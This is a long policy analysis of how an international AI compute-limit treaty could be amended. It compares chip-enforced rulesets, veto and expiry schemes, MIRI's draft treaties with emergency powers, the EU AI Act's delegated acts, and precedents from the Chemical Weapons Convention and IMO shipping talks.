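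Aarne and Petrie discuss an extreme version of this, a ratchet that allows rules only to become more permissive. They imagine a major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The first ruleset could then ban all computations above a moderate size, and later updates could add exceptions for particular kinds of work. Owners would not have to fear that an update could add new surveillance. But if better algorithms made smaller computations dangerous, a strict ratchet would stop the approvers from lowering the limit.

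Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. If an approver refuses to sign any new ruleset and nobody can extend the old one, all the chips lock down. The approver could use this threat to demand concessions unrelated to AI. Aarne and Petrie are especially concerned that an approver might secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign, disabling its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

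A lockdown would not stop all AI computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Some people might even welcome the power to stop the rest, because they believe AI development affects everyone and should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. Aarne and Petrie think this could work if the veto applied only to chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, could fall back on a baseline ruleset that prevents research use.

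### Extending the old ruleset

Requiring fewer signatures to extend the current ruleset would reduce the danger of a lockdown. If one signature were enough, no approver could stop the chips by itself. But an approver could then publicly agree to a stricter ruleset while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips in those data centres could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

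Requiring more signatures makes secret extensions harder but refusals more powerful. With three approvers, the possibilities are as follows.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could secretly keep the old ruleset | Who could stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one approver | All three together |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Only all three together | Any one |

If an extension needs e of n signatures, any e approvers can keep the old ruleset and any n − e + 1 can let it expire. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so the parties can't make both kinds of abuse harder by changing e. Aarne and Petrie would combine a higher number with other safeguards, such as having chips attest to the ruleset they are running. Even then, a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost and therefore couldn't attest.

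### When staying in the agreement pays

A veto may persuade a state to join, but the state could still cheat later. In the full notation of Aarne and Petrie's stability model, introduced earlier, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and neither side gains by breaking it first if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The left side is the expected value of defecting first.

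Aarne and Petrie use U(W) = 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued every additional resource equally might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that cared mainly about keeping what it has would put it near 1. They base P(doom) = 0.1 partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because the survey question allowed for international cooperation, and respondents probably left out smaller catastrophes such as a great-power war.

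These values give the threshold of about 0.74 for P(W|D). If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), defecting is not worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this second threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. For U(W) = 1.5, the correct figure is one third, not two thirds. Aarne and Petrie doubt that any real state would be deterred in this way, because a state with a secure lead could slow down and reduce the risk.

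The leading state may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if P(doom) were above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on a ruleset that addressed the same risks. If P(W|D) is 0.55 under verification, defecting is worth 0.74. Under a ruleset, P(W|D) could be higher for a state that breaks the chips' defences, because its rivals must first free their own chips from the rules. If it is 0.8, defecting is worth 1.08.

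Unanimity makes this worse, because an update that freed everyone's chips would need the violator's signature. The approvers could sign an emergency release in advance, but then whoever held it could end the agreement. A ruleset would be safer if a few hours of forbidden computing were enough to gain a decisive advantage, since even fast verification might be too slow. Aarne and Petrie do not find so quick an advantage particularly plausible at present.

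### How well the model's assumptions hold

Aarne and Petrie's main numerical result depends heavily on the model's assumption that losing to a rival is worth zero, the same as a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, the threshold for P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to about 0.61. If it is worth more than about 0.72, a state gains by defecting even if its chance of winning is only 50%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of making defeat less harmful. In its model, this makes a pause easier to maintain, because a pause is a slower and safer route to the same contest, and a state that pauses may still eventually lose. Aarne and Petrie instead assume that the agreement preserves the balance of power. Making defeat less harmful would therefore help a treaty that only delays the race, but it would make cheating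 more attractive under a treaty that prevents the race.

Roussel and colleagues also allow for a catastrophe that is worse than defeat. In one of their scenarios, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formula implies that two evenly matched states will both pause only if each considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Even then, each must trust the other to pause. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise find that cooperation and racing are both stable when the shared risk outweighs the advantage of being first. States may therefore fail to reach an agreement that would be worth keeping.

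Aarne and Petrie's model does not account for time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause during which both sides stop improving their AI but continue to add computing capacity. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years, because it would have more chips. The leader would then have less time to respond, so preventing cheating would take more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader could catch up so quickly that the agreement would not work even at the start.

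A delay in responding shortens the agreement further. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, Gan's limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. Freeing chips from a ruleset could easily take longer than two months. But if the chips' defences held, adding more chips would not help a violator. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact number of months.

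Gan also shows that a high risk of catastrophe can weaken an agreement. If racing is dangerous enough, one side may prefer to keep waiting even after the other defects, so its threat to race in response is not credible. Aarne and Petrie assume instead that once one side defects, the other will race too. In one version of Gan's model, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

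The assumption that states would detect violations quickly is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis for their claim that a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips can be detected, and they do not say what should happen after detection. A facility a tenth of that size, using the chips from the earlier example, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days.

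Finally, the two sides may see the strategic situation differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September 2026 "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. NIPP (2026), a US national security think tank, argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. It also argues that AI is a general-purpose capability to which arms control methods of counting and capping do not apply. A government that holds these views might doubt that the agreement would preserve the balance of power.

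### The 60 parties with A as an approver

Suppose A, B and the bloc of 58 smaller states are the three approvers. The current ruleset, with its limit of 10^25 FLOP, expires on 1 June. B and the bloc sign an update that lowers the limit to 10^24, but A refuses to sign.

Every chip rejects the update, including those in the 59 states that wanted it. The new limit therefore covers none of the parties' capacity. It would have covered 55% under the default rule if only A had stayed out, and 100% under the Montreal rule. The other states could still lower their own limits by law, but their chips would enforce those limits only if the existing ruleset allowed states to add stricter rules.

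The outcome depends on how many signatures an extension needs. If one is enough, A can extend the old ruleset every three months indefinitely. If two are needed, B and the bloc can refuse, and all the chips covered by the ruleset stop on 1 June. A would lose 45% of the parties' capacity and the others would lose 55%, so refusing would badly hurt them too. The threat might still persuade A to accept a compromise, such as a limit of 5 × 10^24 or an exemption for models that pass safety checks.

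If all three signatures are needed, A can make the same threat and demand that the others drop their proposal. The side that could manage longer without these chips would have the advantage, and a state with many older, unrestricted chips could probably hold out longest.

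## A technical body that acts first and seeks approval afterwards

Under the procedures described so far, a change takes effect only after enough states have voted for it, signed it or let a deadline pass. Some researchers think AI develops too quickly for this. They would let an international official change a compute limit immediately and ask governments to confirm the change later. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation, has drafted two agreements that work this way. Both aim to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks.

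### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding algorithms that achieve more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP a year from now will produce a model that would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train today. After m months, a run at a fixed limit achieves as much as a run 6^(m/12) times as large would have at the start.

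| Procedure | Months | Growth in what a run at the limit can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day period for objections | 3 | 1.6 times |
| Montreal adjustment, minimum | 12 | 6 times |
| SOLAS amendment, minimum | 18 | 15 times |
| SOLAS amendment, default period for objections | 30 | 88 times |

The SOLAS figures start at adoption, whereas the Montreal figure starts at the proposal. Adding the six months' notice that SOLAS requires raises the SOLAS figures to 24 and 36 months, which correspond to growth of 36 and 216 times.

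In the example of the 60 parties, about 15 months of progress would cancel the proposed tenfold cut from 10^25 to 10^24. Under SOLAS procedures, the cut would take effect at least 18 months after adoption. By then, a run at the new limit would achieve about one and a half times as much as a run at the old limit did on the day of the vote.

A limit of 10^24 may also be less strict than it sounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Many used considerably less. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 could match one of 10^26 after about 31 months. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong comment *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since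 smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be dangerous. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

Anthropic has changed its advice on training-compute thresholds. When it supported a California AI law, it described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models.

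The sixfold rate is an estimate and may change. At threefold a year, a fixed limit would weaken by a factor of 3 in 12 months, 5 in 18 months and 16 in 30 months. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, though these do not measure training efficiency. The MIRI drafts would also restrict research into better algorithms, which should slow the growth, but MIRI's team expects some progress to continue.

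Governments could handle steady progress with a schedule agreed in advance, without giving an official emergency powers. If they expected sixfold growth, they could divide the limit by six every year, from 10^25 to about 1.7 × 10^24 after twelve months, and vote only to change the pace. The original Montreal Protocol scheduled its halving of CFC consumption in much the same way. The better argument for emergency powers is that progress may be unexpected, for instance if a new training method made the existing limit unsafe within weeks.

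A different measure might also need fewer updates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms reduce this loss too, so they would not weaken such a limit in the same way. But Kaplan notes that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. MIRI's team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but thinks nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

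### Thirty days without a vote

MIRI's team has published its proposal in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a 2025 book about superintelligence, describes a treaty with a broad governing council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, instead puts the United States and China in charge. They are called the annotated treaty and the US-China draft below.

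Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23, and they require developers to report runs above 10^22 in advance. If inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general of the technical body that oversees these rules can immediately change the thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council has approved it, whereas under SOLAS silence counts as acceptance.

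In the annotated treaty, the council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep a new limit in force for every party. All six could come from elected members, with the United States and China absent.

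The council needs a two-thirds majority to let a particular activity, such as training medical AI, exceed the limit, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone, provided the director-general has proposed it. A real treaty would probably need to make raising the limit at least as hard as granting an exception.

In the US-China draft, the council starts with two members, and each has a veto. Either could therefore end an emergency change after thirty days by refusing to approve it. It is less clear whether a veto could end the change sooner, because the draft gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions in general but also keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft does not settle the question. MIRI's team chose a small council so that fewer states would have to agree to change the rules.

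The two governments could also tighten the rules without changing a threshold. Under the US-China draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins. Either country could therefore stop a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, even though it is within the limit. The veto prevents one country from making a stricter limit permanent, but it does not guarantee that developers can use all the computation the limit allows.

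### Amending the treaty itself

The two versions differ even more on changes to the main text. Under article XIV of the annotated treaty, any party may propose an amendment, and at least a third of the parties must support considering it. If the council recommends the amendment, parties have 90 days to reject it. Silence counts as acceptance, but a single rejection stops the amendment because the article requires all parties to accept it.

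At least 20 of the 60 parties would have to support considering an amendment, and any one party could then block it. Blocking an amendment under SOLAS's rule is much harder, since it takes either 21 objecting parties or objectors that together hold half the capacity. A small state could therefore prevent a change to the council's voting rules, but could not stop the council from cutting the compute limit to a tenth of its current level.

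Under the US-China draft, the council sends proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, and the amendments take effect once the council's members agree. There is no 90-day rule. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. The United States and China could therefore rewrite any article for everyone, and a party that disagreed could only withdraw.

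| Decision | Annotated treaty | US-China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-general alone, for thirty days | Director-general alone, for thirty days |
| Keeping the change afterwards | Majority of the council members voting | United States and China together |
| Amending the main text | Council recommendation, then no rejection by any party for 90 days | United States and China together |

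### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Novichok

The annotated treaty's 90-day rule closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, but the annotated treaty applies the rule to its main text. The convention allows it only for administrative or technical changes to the annexes, and excludes some parts of them, such as the rules on surprise inspections. A full amendment to the convention needs a special conference, the votes of a majority of all parties and no vote against. It takes effect for all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it.

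Under the convention's simpler procedure, a state sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. If each step takes the full time allowed, the procedure lasts about a year.

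If a state objects, the conference of all parties decides on the change at its next session, including whether it qualifies as technical. One state can therefore delay the change but cannot veto it alone, whereas under the annotated treaty an objection would defeat it. MIRI's team mentions this procedure in its notes on the US-China draft and suggests adding something similar.

The parties tested the procedure after someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed on 16 October 2018 to add two families of such chemicals to the most tightly controlled list. The council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. A party that the document does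 not name then objected.

Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, and a state objected during that procedure too. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia consulted the three other sponsors and then submitted a modified proposal in September 2019. The modified proposal dropped one group of chemicals, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. This allowed the conference to adopt both proposals by consensus on 27 November, after what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling". Chemistry World reports that these were the first chemicals the parties had added to the annex since the convention took effect in 1997.

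Without the objection, the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. Because changes normally take effect 180 days after approval, the earliest possible date became 25 May 2020, more than 19 months after the three states made the proposal. The objection delayed the change by at least seven months, but it may have helped to produce a compromise that Russia could accept. If the amount that a run can achieve with the same compute grew sixfold a year, a run at a compute limit could achieve almost 18 times as much after a 19-month wait. The delay mattered less for Novichok because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not.

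### The European Union's delegated acts

The European Union already has a quick procedure for changing an AI compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer additional duties. Article 51 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the EU's lawmakers have given it.

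The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the safeguards. The Commission must first consult experts named by the member states. After it adopts an act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects, but it can do so sooner if both say they won't object. No government has the right to opt out on its own.

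This is faster than the treaty procedures, but the Commission must still wait out the months allowed for objections before a new threshold takes effect. If nobody objects, the change then applies. Under the MIRI drafts, a new threshold would apply immediately, but an emergency change would end if nobody approved it.

The Commission has had this power since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still has a threshold of 10^25. If what developers could achieve with that much computation grew sixfold a year, it would have grown about 36 times in those two years. A quick procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the threshold will keep up with the technology.

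The Commission may also have reason to raise the threshold. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, and a higher threshold may do that better if leading developers use much more computation than before. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models above 10^25, according to an estimate in MIRI's summary. A limit meant to prevent dangerous capabilities should instead fall as algorithms improve, however many models are above it.

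### The 60 parties and an emergency change

Suppose the 60 parties have a director-general who learns of a new training method on 1 June and immediately lowers the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. The lower limit now applies to all the parties' computing capacity, including A's 45%, although no government has voted for it.

Under the annotated treaty's rules, a council of 15 must approve the change by 1 July. If A and B have seats and vote against it while the other 13 members vote in favour, the lower limit stays in force for everyone. A and B hold 70% of the capacity but would need six more votes to defeat the change. Under the US-China rules, with A and B as the only council members, A alone could end the change, and all 60 parties would return to the old limit.

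Neither draft relies on chips to enforce the limit. Governments would ban training runs above the limit under their own laws, and the technical body could choose how to check compliance, for example with inspectors, cameras or mechanisms on the chips. If chips did enforce the limit, the director-general would need a key that could change it for thirty days without other signatures. Extending the change would require signatures from the council.

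The chips' licences would have to be much shorter than in the earlier example. An owner who had obtained a 90-day licence on 31 May could ignore the update until the update itself lapsed on 1 July. Even monthly licences would let some owners avoid the update for almost all of the emergency period. One-day licences would solve this, but every data centre would need a new one each day.

The update would also have to contain its own end date. Under the treaty, the old limit would return automatically if the council did nothing. But if the update simply set the limit at 10^24, rollback protection would keep that limit in force on the chips until someone signed another update. The update could instead make the chips restore the old limit after thirty days unless they received the council's approval. For that, the chips would need a secure clock that owners could not move forward.

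### Errors, capture and emergencies that do not end

The director-general could make a mistake, especially when acting on early evidence. The cluster of ten thousand chips described earlier could complete about two and a half training runs of 10^25 FLOP in thirty days, so a mistaken reduction would make its owner lose at most that much large-scale training before the council had to decide. Risking that loss may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be harder to justify if false alarms were common.

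Raising the limit by mistake would be much worse. A developer could train a dangerous model in less than thirty days, and restoring the old limit would not make the model disappear. Both drafts refer to "changes" to the thresholds, which would include increases, though the director-general may act without approval only if inaction poses a security risk. A treaty could easily reduce the danger by allowing emergency reductions but requiring a vote before any increase.

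Whoever controlled the director-general could also misuse the power. In the annotated treaty, the council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or remove the director-general, so six of its 15 members could block the removal of one who favoured them. In the US-China draft, removal appears to need both countries' agreement, so either could protect a friendly director-general, though the other could still veto that person's decisions.

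The director-general could exploit the reports that developers must file on planned runs above 10^22 FLOP, which include their training code and an estimate of the computation they will use. If a company in B planned a run of 8 × 10^23, a director-general who favoured A could lower the limit to 5 × 10^23 just before the run started. The new limit would formally apply to everyone, and even if it lapsed after thirty days, the company would have lost a month. MIRI's team acknowledges that its agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian control, but considers the current course of AI development riskier.

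Temporary changes might also become permanent. Neither draft requires the council to vote again once it approves an emergency change, so a limit introduced because of a brief scare could last for years. Under the annotated treaty, a later majority could raise the limit again only if the director-general proposed it. Under the US-China draft, either country could block the increase. Neither draft stops the director-general from reintroducing the same change on the thirty-first day after the council has failed to approve it.

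The US-China draft's notes present review by the council as protection against "overzealous actors" who could impose misguided restrictions. In the EU, the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time. But revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force, and the power renews automatically every five years unless one of them objects. An AI treaty could go further by making every approved emergency change expire after a year and barring the director-general from repeating a rejected change without new evidence.

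## Is a limit on AI computing a technical detail?

Governments let committees change technical details quickly because they expect such changes to matter little politically. A compute limit determines which companies and countries may build which AI models, even though it looks like a technical detail because it is only a number. Governments have been arguing over a similar question in shipping since 2025, namely whether IMO can use its normal procedure for engine and fuel rules to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, under a plan called the Net-Zero Framework.

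### A carbon price in a technical annex

The framework would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage and set two targets for greenhouse gas emissions from a ship's fuel per unit of energy, according to *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. A ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units" by paying into a new IMO fund. A ship that beat the stricter target could save its surplus for later, and ships using fuels with almost no emissions could receive payments from the fund. The targets would run from 2028 to 2035, and the fund would also help developing countries make their shipping cleaner, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

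The drafters put all this in a new chapter of Annex VI, the air pollution annex to MARPOL, IMO's convention on pollution from ships. IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee can change Annex VI by tacit acceptance. The *MEPC 83 Meeting Summary* from LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry, explains that adopting a change under article 16 of the convention takes a two-thirds majority of the Annex VI parties. The change then takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

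The parties have at least ten months to object, and the change takes effect six months after that, so the shipping association BIMCO (2025) gives 16 months as the minimum. It says the committee always changes MARPOL this way, which gives shipowners a definite date to plan for.

Article 16 also lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts a change to an annex. In that case, two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the tonnage, must notify IMO that they accept the change.

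### The attempt to switch procedures

The committee approved the draft framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). The formal decision under article 16 was due at a special session in October. On the second day of that session, the United States, supported by Saudi Arabia and other opponents of the framework, asked the committee to use explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that they argued a slower procedure suited a proposal that divided the members so deeply and might make trade more expensive. The United States also accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal".

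A majority of countries urged the committee to keep tacit acceptance. Supporters of the framework replied that IMO had used the procedure for more than 50 years, that the drafters had designed the framework for it, and that nobody had questioned it before that day. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". The six sets of ship safety amendments that never took effect under the 1960 convention are good evidence of that. But governments had no strong objection to those amendments, and 50 years of success with rules that most governments accept does not prove that tacit acceptance suits a rule that many of them oppose.

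The choice of procedure can decide the outcome. Suppose the 60 parties in the AI example used MARPOL's version of explicit acceptance, with computing capacity in place of tonnage. The limit of 10^24 FLOP would need acceptances from 40 parties that together hold at least half of the capacity. The 59 parties other than A hold 55%, so if A refused, ten small states with about 5% between them could defeat the limit by not replying. Under tacit acceptance, the same ten would have to send in objections.

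The United States could have avoided being bound by the framework by objecting in time. But operators of foreign ships carrying American goods would still have paid the charge, and could have passed the cost on to their customers. By contrast, an opt-out from a compute limit would free A from the limit and leave the other states exposed to whatever A built.

The committee never decided which procedure to use. According to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), the drafting group left both options in the text, and the session ended before the committee reviewed it. On 17 October, governments voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year. China, India and Panama, which had backed the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

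Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, writes that the challenge to tacit acceptance "crystallised the divide" among the delegates. But the challenge may not have changed the result. If governments had split the same way on the framework itself, it would have received 49 of 106 votes (46%), far short of the two thirds it needed, and would have failed before any government's silence could count as acceptance.

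### Too important, or the wrong kind of rule

In 2026, opponents made two separate arguments against using the quick procedure. The United States argued that the matter was too important. In a paper submitted in March and quoted by Shipping Telegraph, it called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026) records that the United States wanted explicit acceptance for any regulation of ships' greenhouse gas emissions, so even a version without a carbon price would need it.

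The United Arab Emirates argued instead that mandatory payments were the wrong kind of rule for the annex. It said the new fund needed its own convention and should not come from a change to "a technical instrument". As a precedent, it pointed to how governments had set up the international funds that compensate oil spill victims. It was still willing to treat the framework's fuel standard as a technical measure, even though that standard alone could cost shipowners a great deal, and it wanted IMO to work on the standard first.

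*Conventional Fuels the Only Winner* (Lasek, 2026), an analysis for the marine fuel industry, reports that by November 2026 several delegations were arguing that mandatory contributions fell outside Annex VI. Lasek points out that a state can make this argument however much the others adjust the figures. Supporters of the framework had already replied in the spring that its technical and economic parts could not be separated, because a fair transition depended on the balance between them.

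The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not vote on the framework. It kept negotiating on the Friday set aside for a vote, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) had reported it would. Governments agreed only on an outline for a new legal text that would enter into force in 2029, with the first compliance period starting in January 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision that damaged unity could make the later work on guidelines and certification harder.

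The outline would replace the two sets of targets with a single set that later splits in two, but Carbon Brief notes that it gives neither the date of the split nor the new targets. The outline would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Talks on the new text will resume in April 2027. According to *The IMO Deferred the Price. It Didn't Defer the Paperwork* (Zafeiropoulos, 2026), Dominguez has warned that governments must circulate any substantive change for six months before adopting it. If they settle the text in April, they could adopt it in October 2027 at the earliest, and it could take effect in February 2029, 46 months after the committee approved the first draft. If AI training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run at a fixed compute limit could achieve more than 900 times as much by the end of those 46 months.

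### How far the shipping case applies

Since the committee never adopted the framework, no government has had to decide whether to object to it, and nobody knows whether tacit acceptance would have worked. It is also unclear from this case how much the legal arguments mattered. The United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, as ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. Some governments may have switched sides for that reason alone.

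The case does show that a government can consent to a procedure in advance and still challenge it later. MARPOL's parties agreed to tacit acceptance when they joined, but the convention sets no limit on how much a change to an annex may cost. It also lets the committee choose explicit acceptance at the last moment, which gave the framework's opponents a chance to challenge the procedure. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by stating in its main text which procedure applies to each kind of change.

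The American argument is more relevant to a compute limit. Lowering a limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP creates no new kind of duty, but A would consider it extremely important. The Emirati argument applies better to a new rule on permitted uses, or to an attempt to add a fee on computing to a treaty's list of technical specifications.

### Keeping a limit as strict as it was

Whether a lower compute limit is a technical change depends largely on why the parties want it. Suppose they chose 10^25 FLOP because they believed larger training runs could produce dangerous models. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce the same models after about 15 months, so lowering the limit to 10^24 would keep the original bargain. Experts can estimate how much algorithms have improved, and a government that accepted the first limit has little reason to say it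 never agreed to the second.

If the parties make the same cut in the first month, they are making a new bargain, accepting less risk and giving up more of the benefits of AI. No measurement can show whether that choice is right. The figures are identical in both cases, so a rule that classifies changes by form alone would treat both the same way.

Lowering the limit can hurt some states more than others, even when the cut only offsets gains in training efficiency. If state B's developers are a year behind state A's in efficiency, a lower limit based on A's methods would stop B from training models it could train before. B would then have good reason to call the change political.

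Existing treaties have different rules for changing important numbers. The Montreal Protocol's CFC limit could change by adjustment, while a country's emission target under the Kyoto Protocol could change only with that country's written consent. A uniform compute limit looks more like the CFC limit, because it applies to every party. But A has the most to lose from it, so A would probably demand a consent requirement like Kyoto's.

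### Six kinds of change

No treaty has sorted chip rules in this way, but the precedents suggest a different procedure for each kind of change.

| Change to the chip rules | Closest precedent | Procedure it supports |
|---|---|---|
| How FLOP are counted | The Montreal Protocol's ozone-depleting potentials | Binding majority decision, if the effect on the limit is small |
| Security patch | Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though these are too slow | Immediate release, then tacit acceptance |
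| Limit moved within an agreed range | Montreal adjustments | Binding majority decision |
| Limit moved outside the range | Kyoto's national emission targets | Explicit acceptance |
| New category of forbidden use | New substances under the Montreal Protocol | Explicit acceptance |
| Who signs updates | The articles of SOLAS | Explicit acceptance, with a high threshold |

A majority can reasonably decide questions of measurement, such as how FLOP are counted. IMO recently did this in the middle of the dispute over the framework. At a working group in November 2026, the chair decided, by a majority of 25 to 19, that sellers of fossil fuels may use verified figures for the emissions from producing a fuel instead of a default value. According to Zafeiropoulos, the chair openly defended majority decisions on technical matters as the only way to make progress. The committee must still adopt the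 change, which is hardly neutral because it would help suppliers with clean refineries and hurt those without them.

Counting rules for chips would also have winners and losers. Suppose a treaty counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation on 16-bit numbers. A run of 2 × 10^25 8-bit operations then just meets a limit of 10^25. If a majority decides to count 8-bit operations in full, the same run is twice the limit. The treaty could prevent this by defining a few standard training runs and recalculating their totals under any proposed counting rule. If a total changed by more than, say, 10%, the parties would have to treat the proposal as a change to the limit itself.

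The Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler procedure can take about a year, which is far too slow for patching a flaw that lets owners evade the limit. Circulating the patch for 90 days would also show every owner where to look for the flaw. A technical body should therefore be able to release a security patch at once. The thirty-day lapse in the MIRI drafts would not suit a patch, because the flaw would return when the patch lapsed. It makes more sense to treat a patch as confirmed if no one objects, and to have all the parties review it if someone does.

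This only works if a patch cannot secretly change which computations the chips allow. Each government's experts would need to read the patch's source code, not just check the compute limit, because a patch can also replace the code that applies the limit. They would also need to confirm that the source code produces exactly the file that the chips receive. A small group of these experts could do this before the release if the treaty gave them early access.

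If a treaty fixes the range within which a majority can move the computing limit, a state knows before ratifying how strict the limit could become, and can refuse to join if that is too strict. This partly answers the American objection about the size of changes, because the parties would have agreed on the largest possible change in advance. They would not have agreed in advance to a change outside the range. The Montreal precedent would still allow a binding vote on such a change, but requiring explicit acceptance is safer because the shipping dispute suggests that a major power would fight the voting procedure itself.

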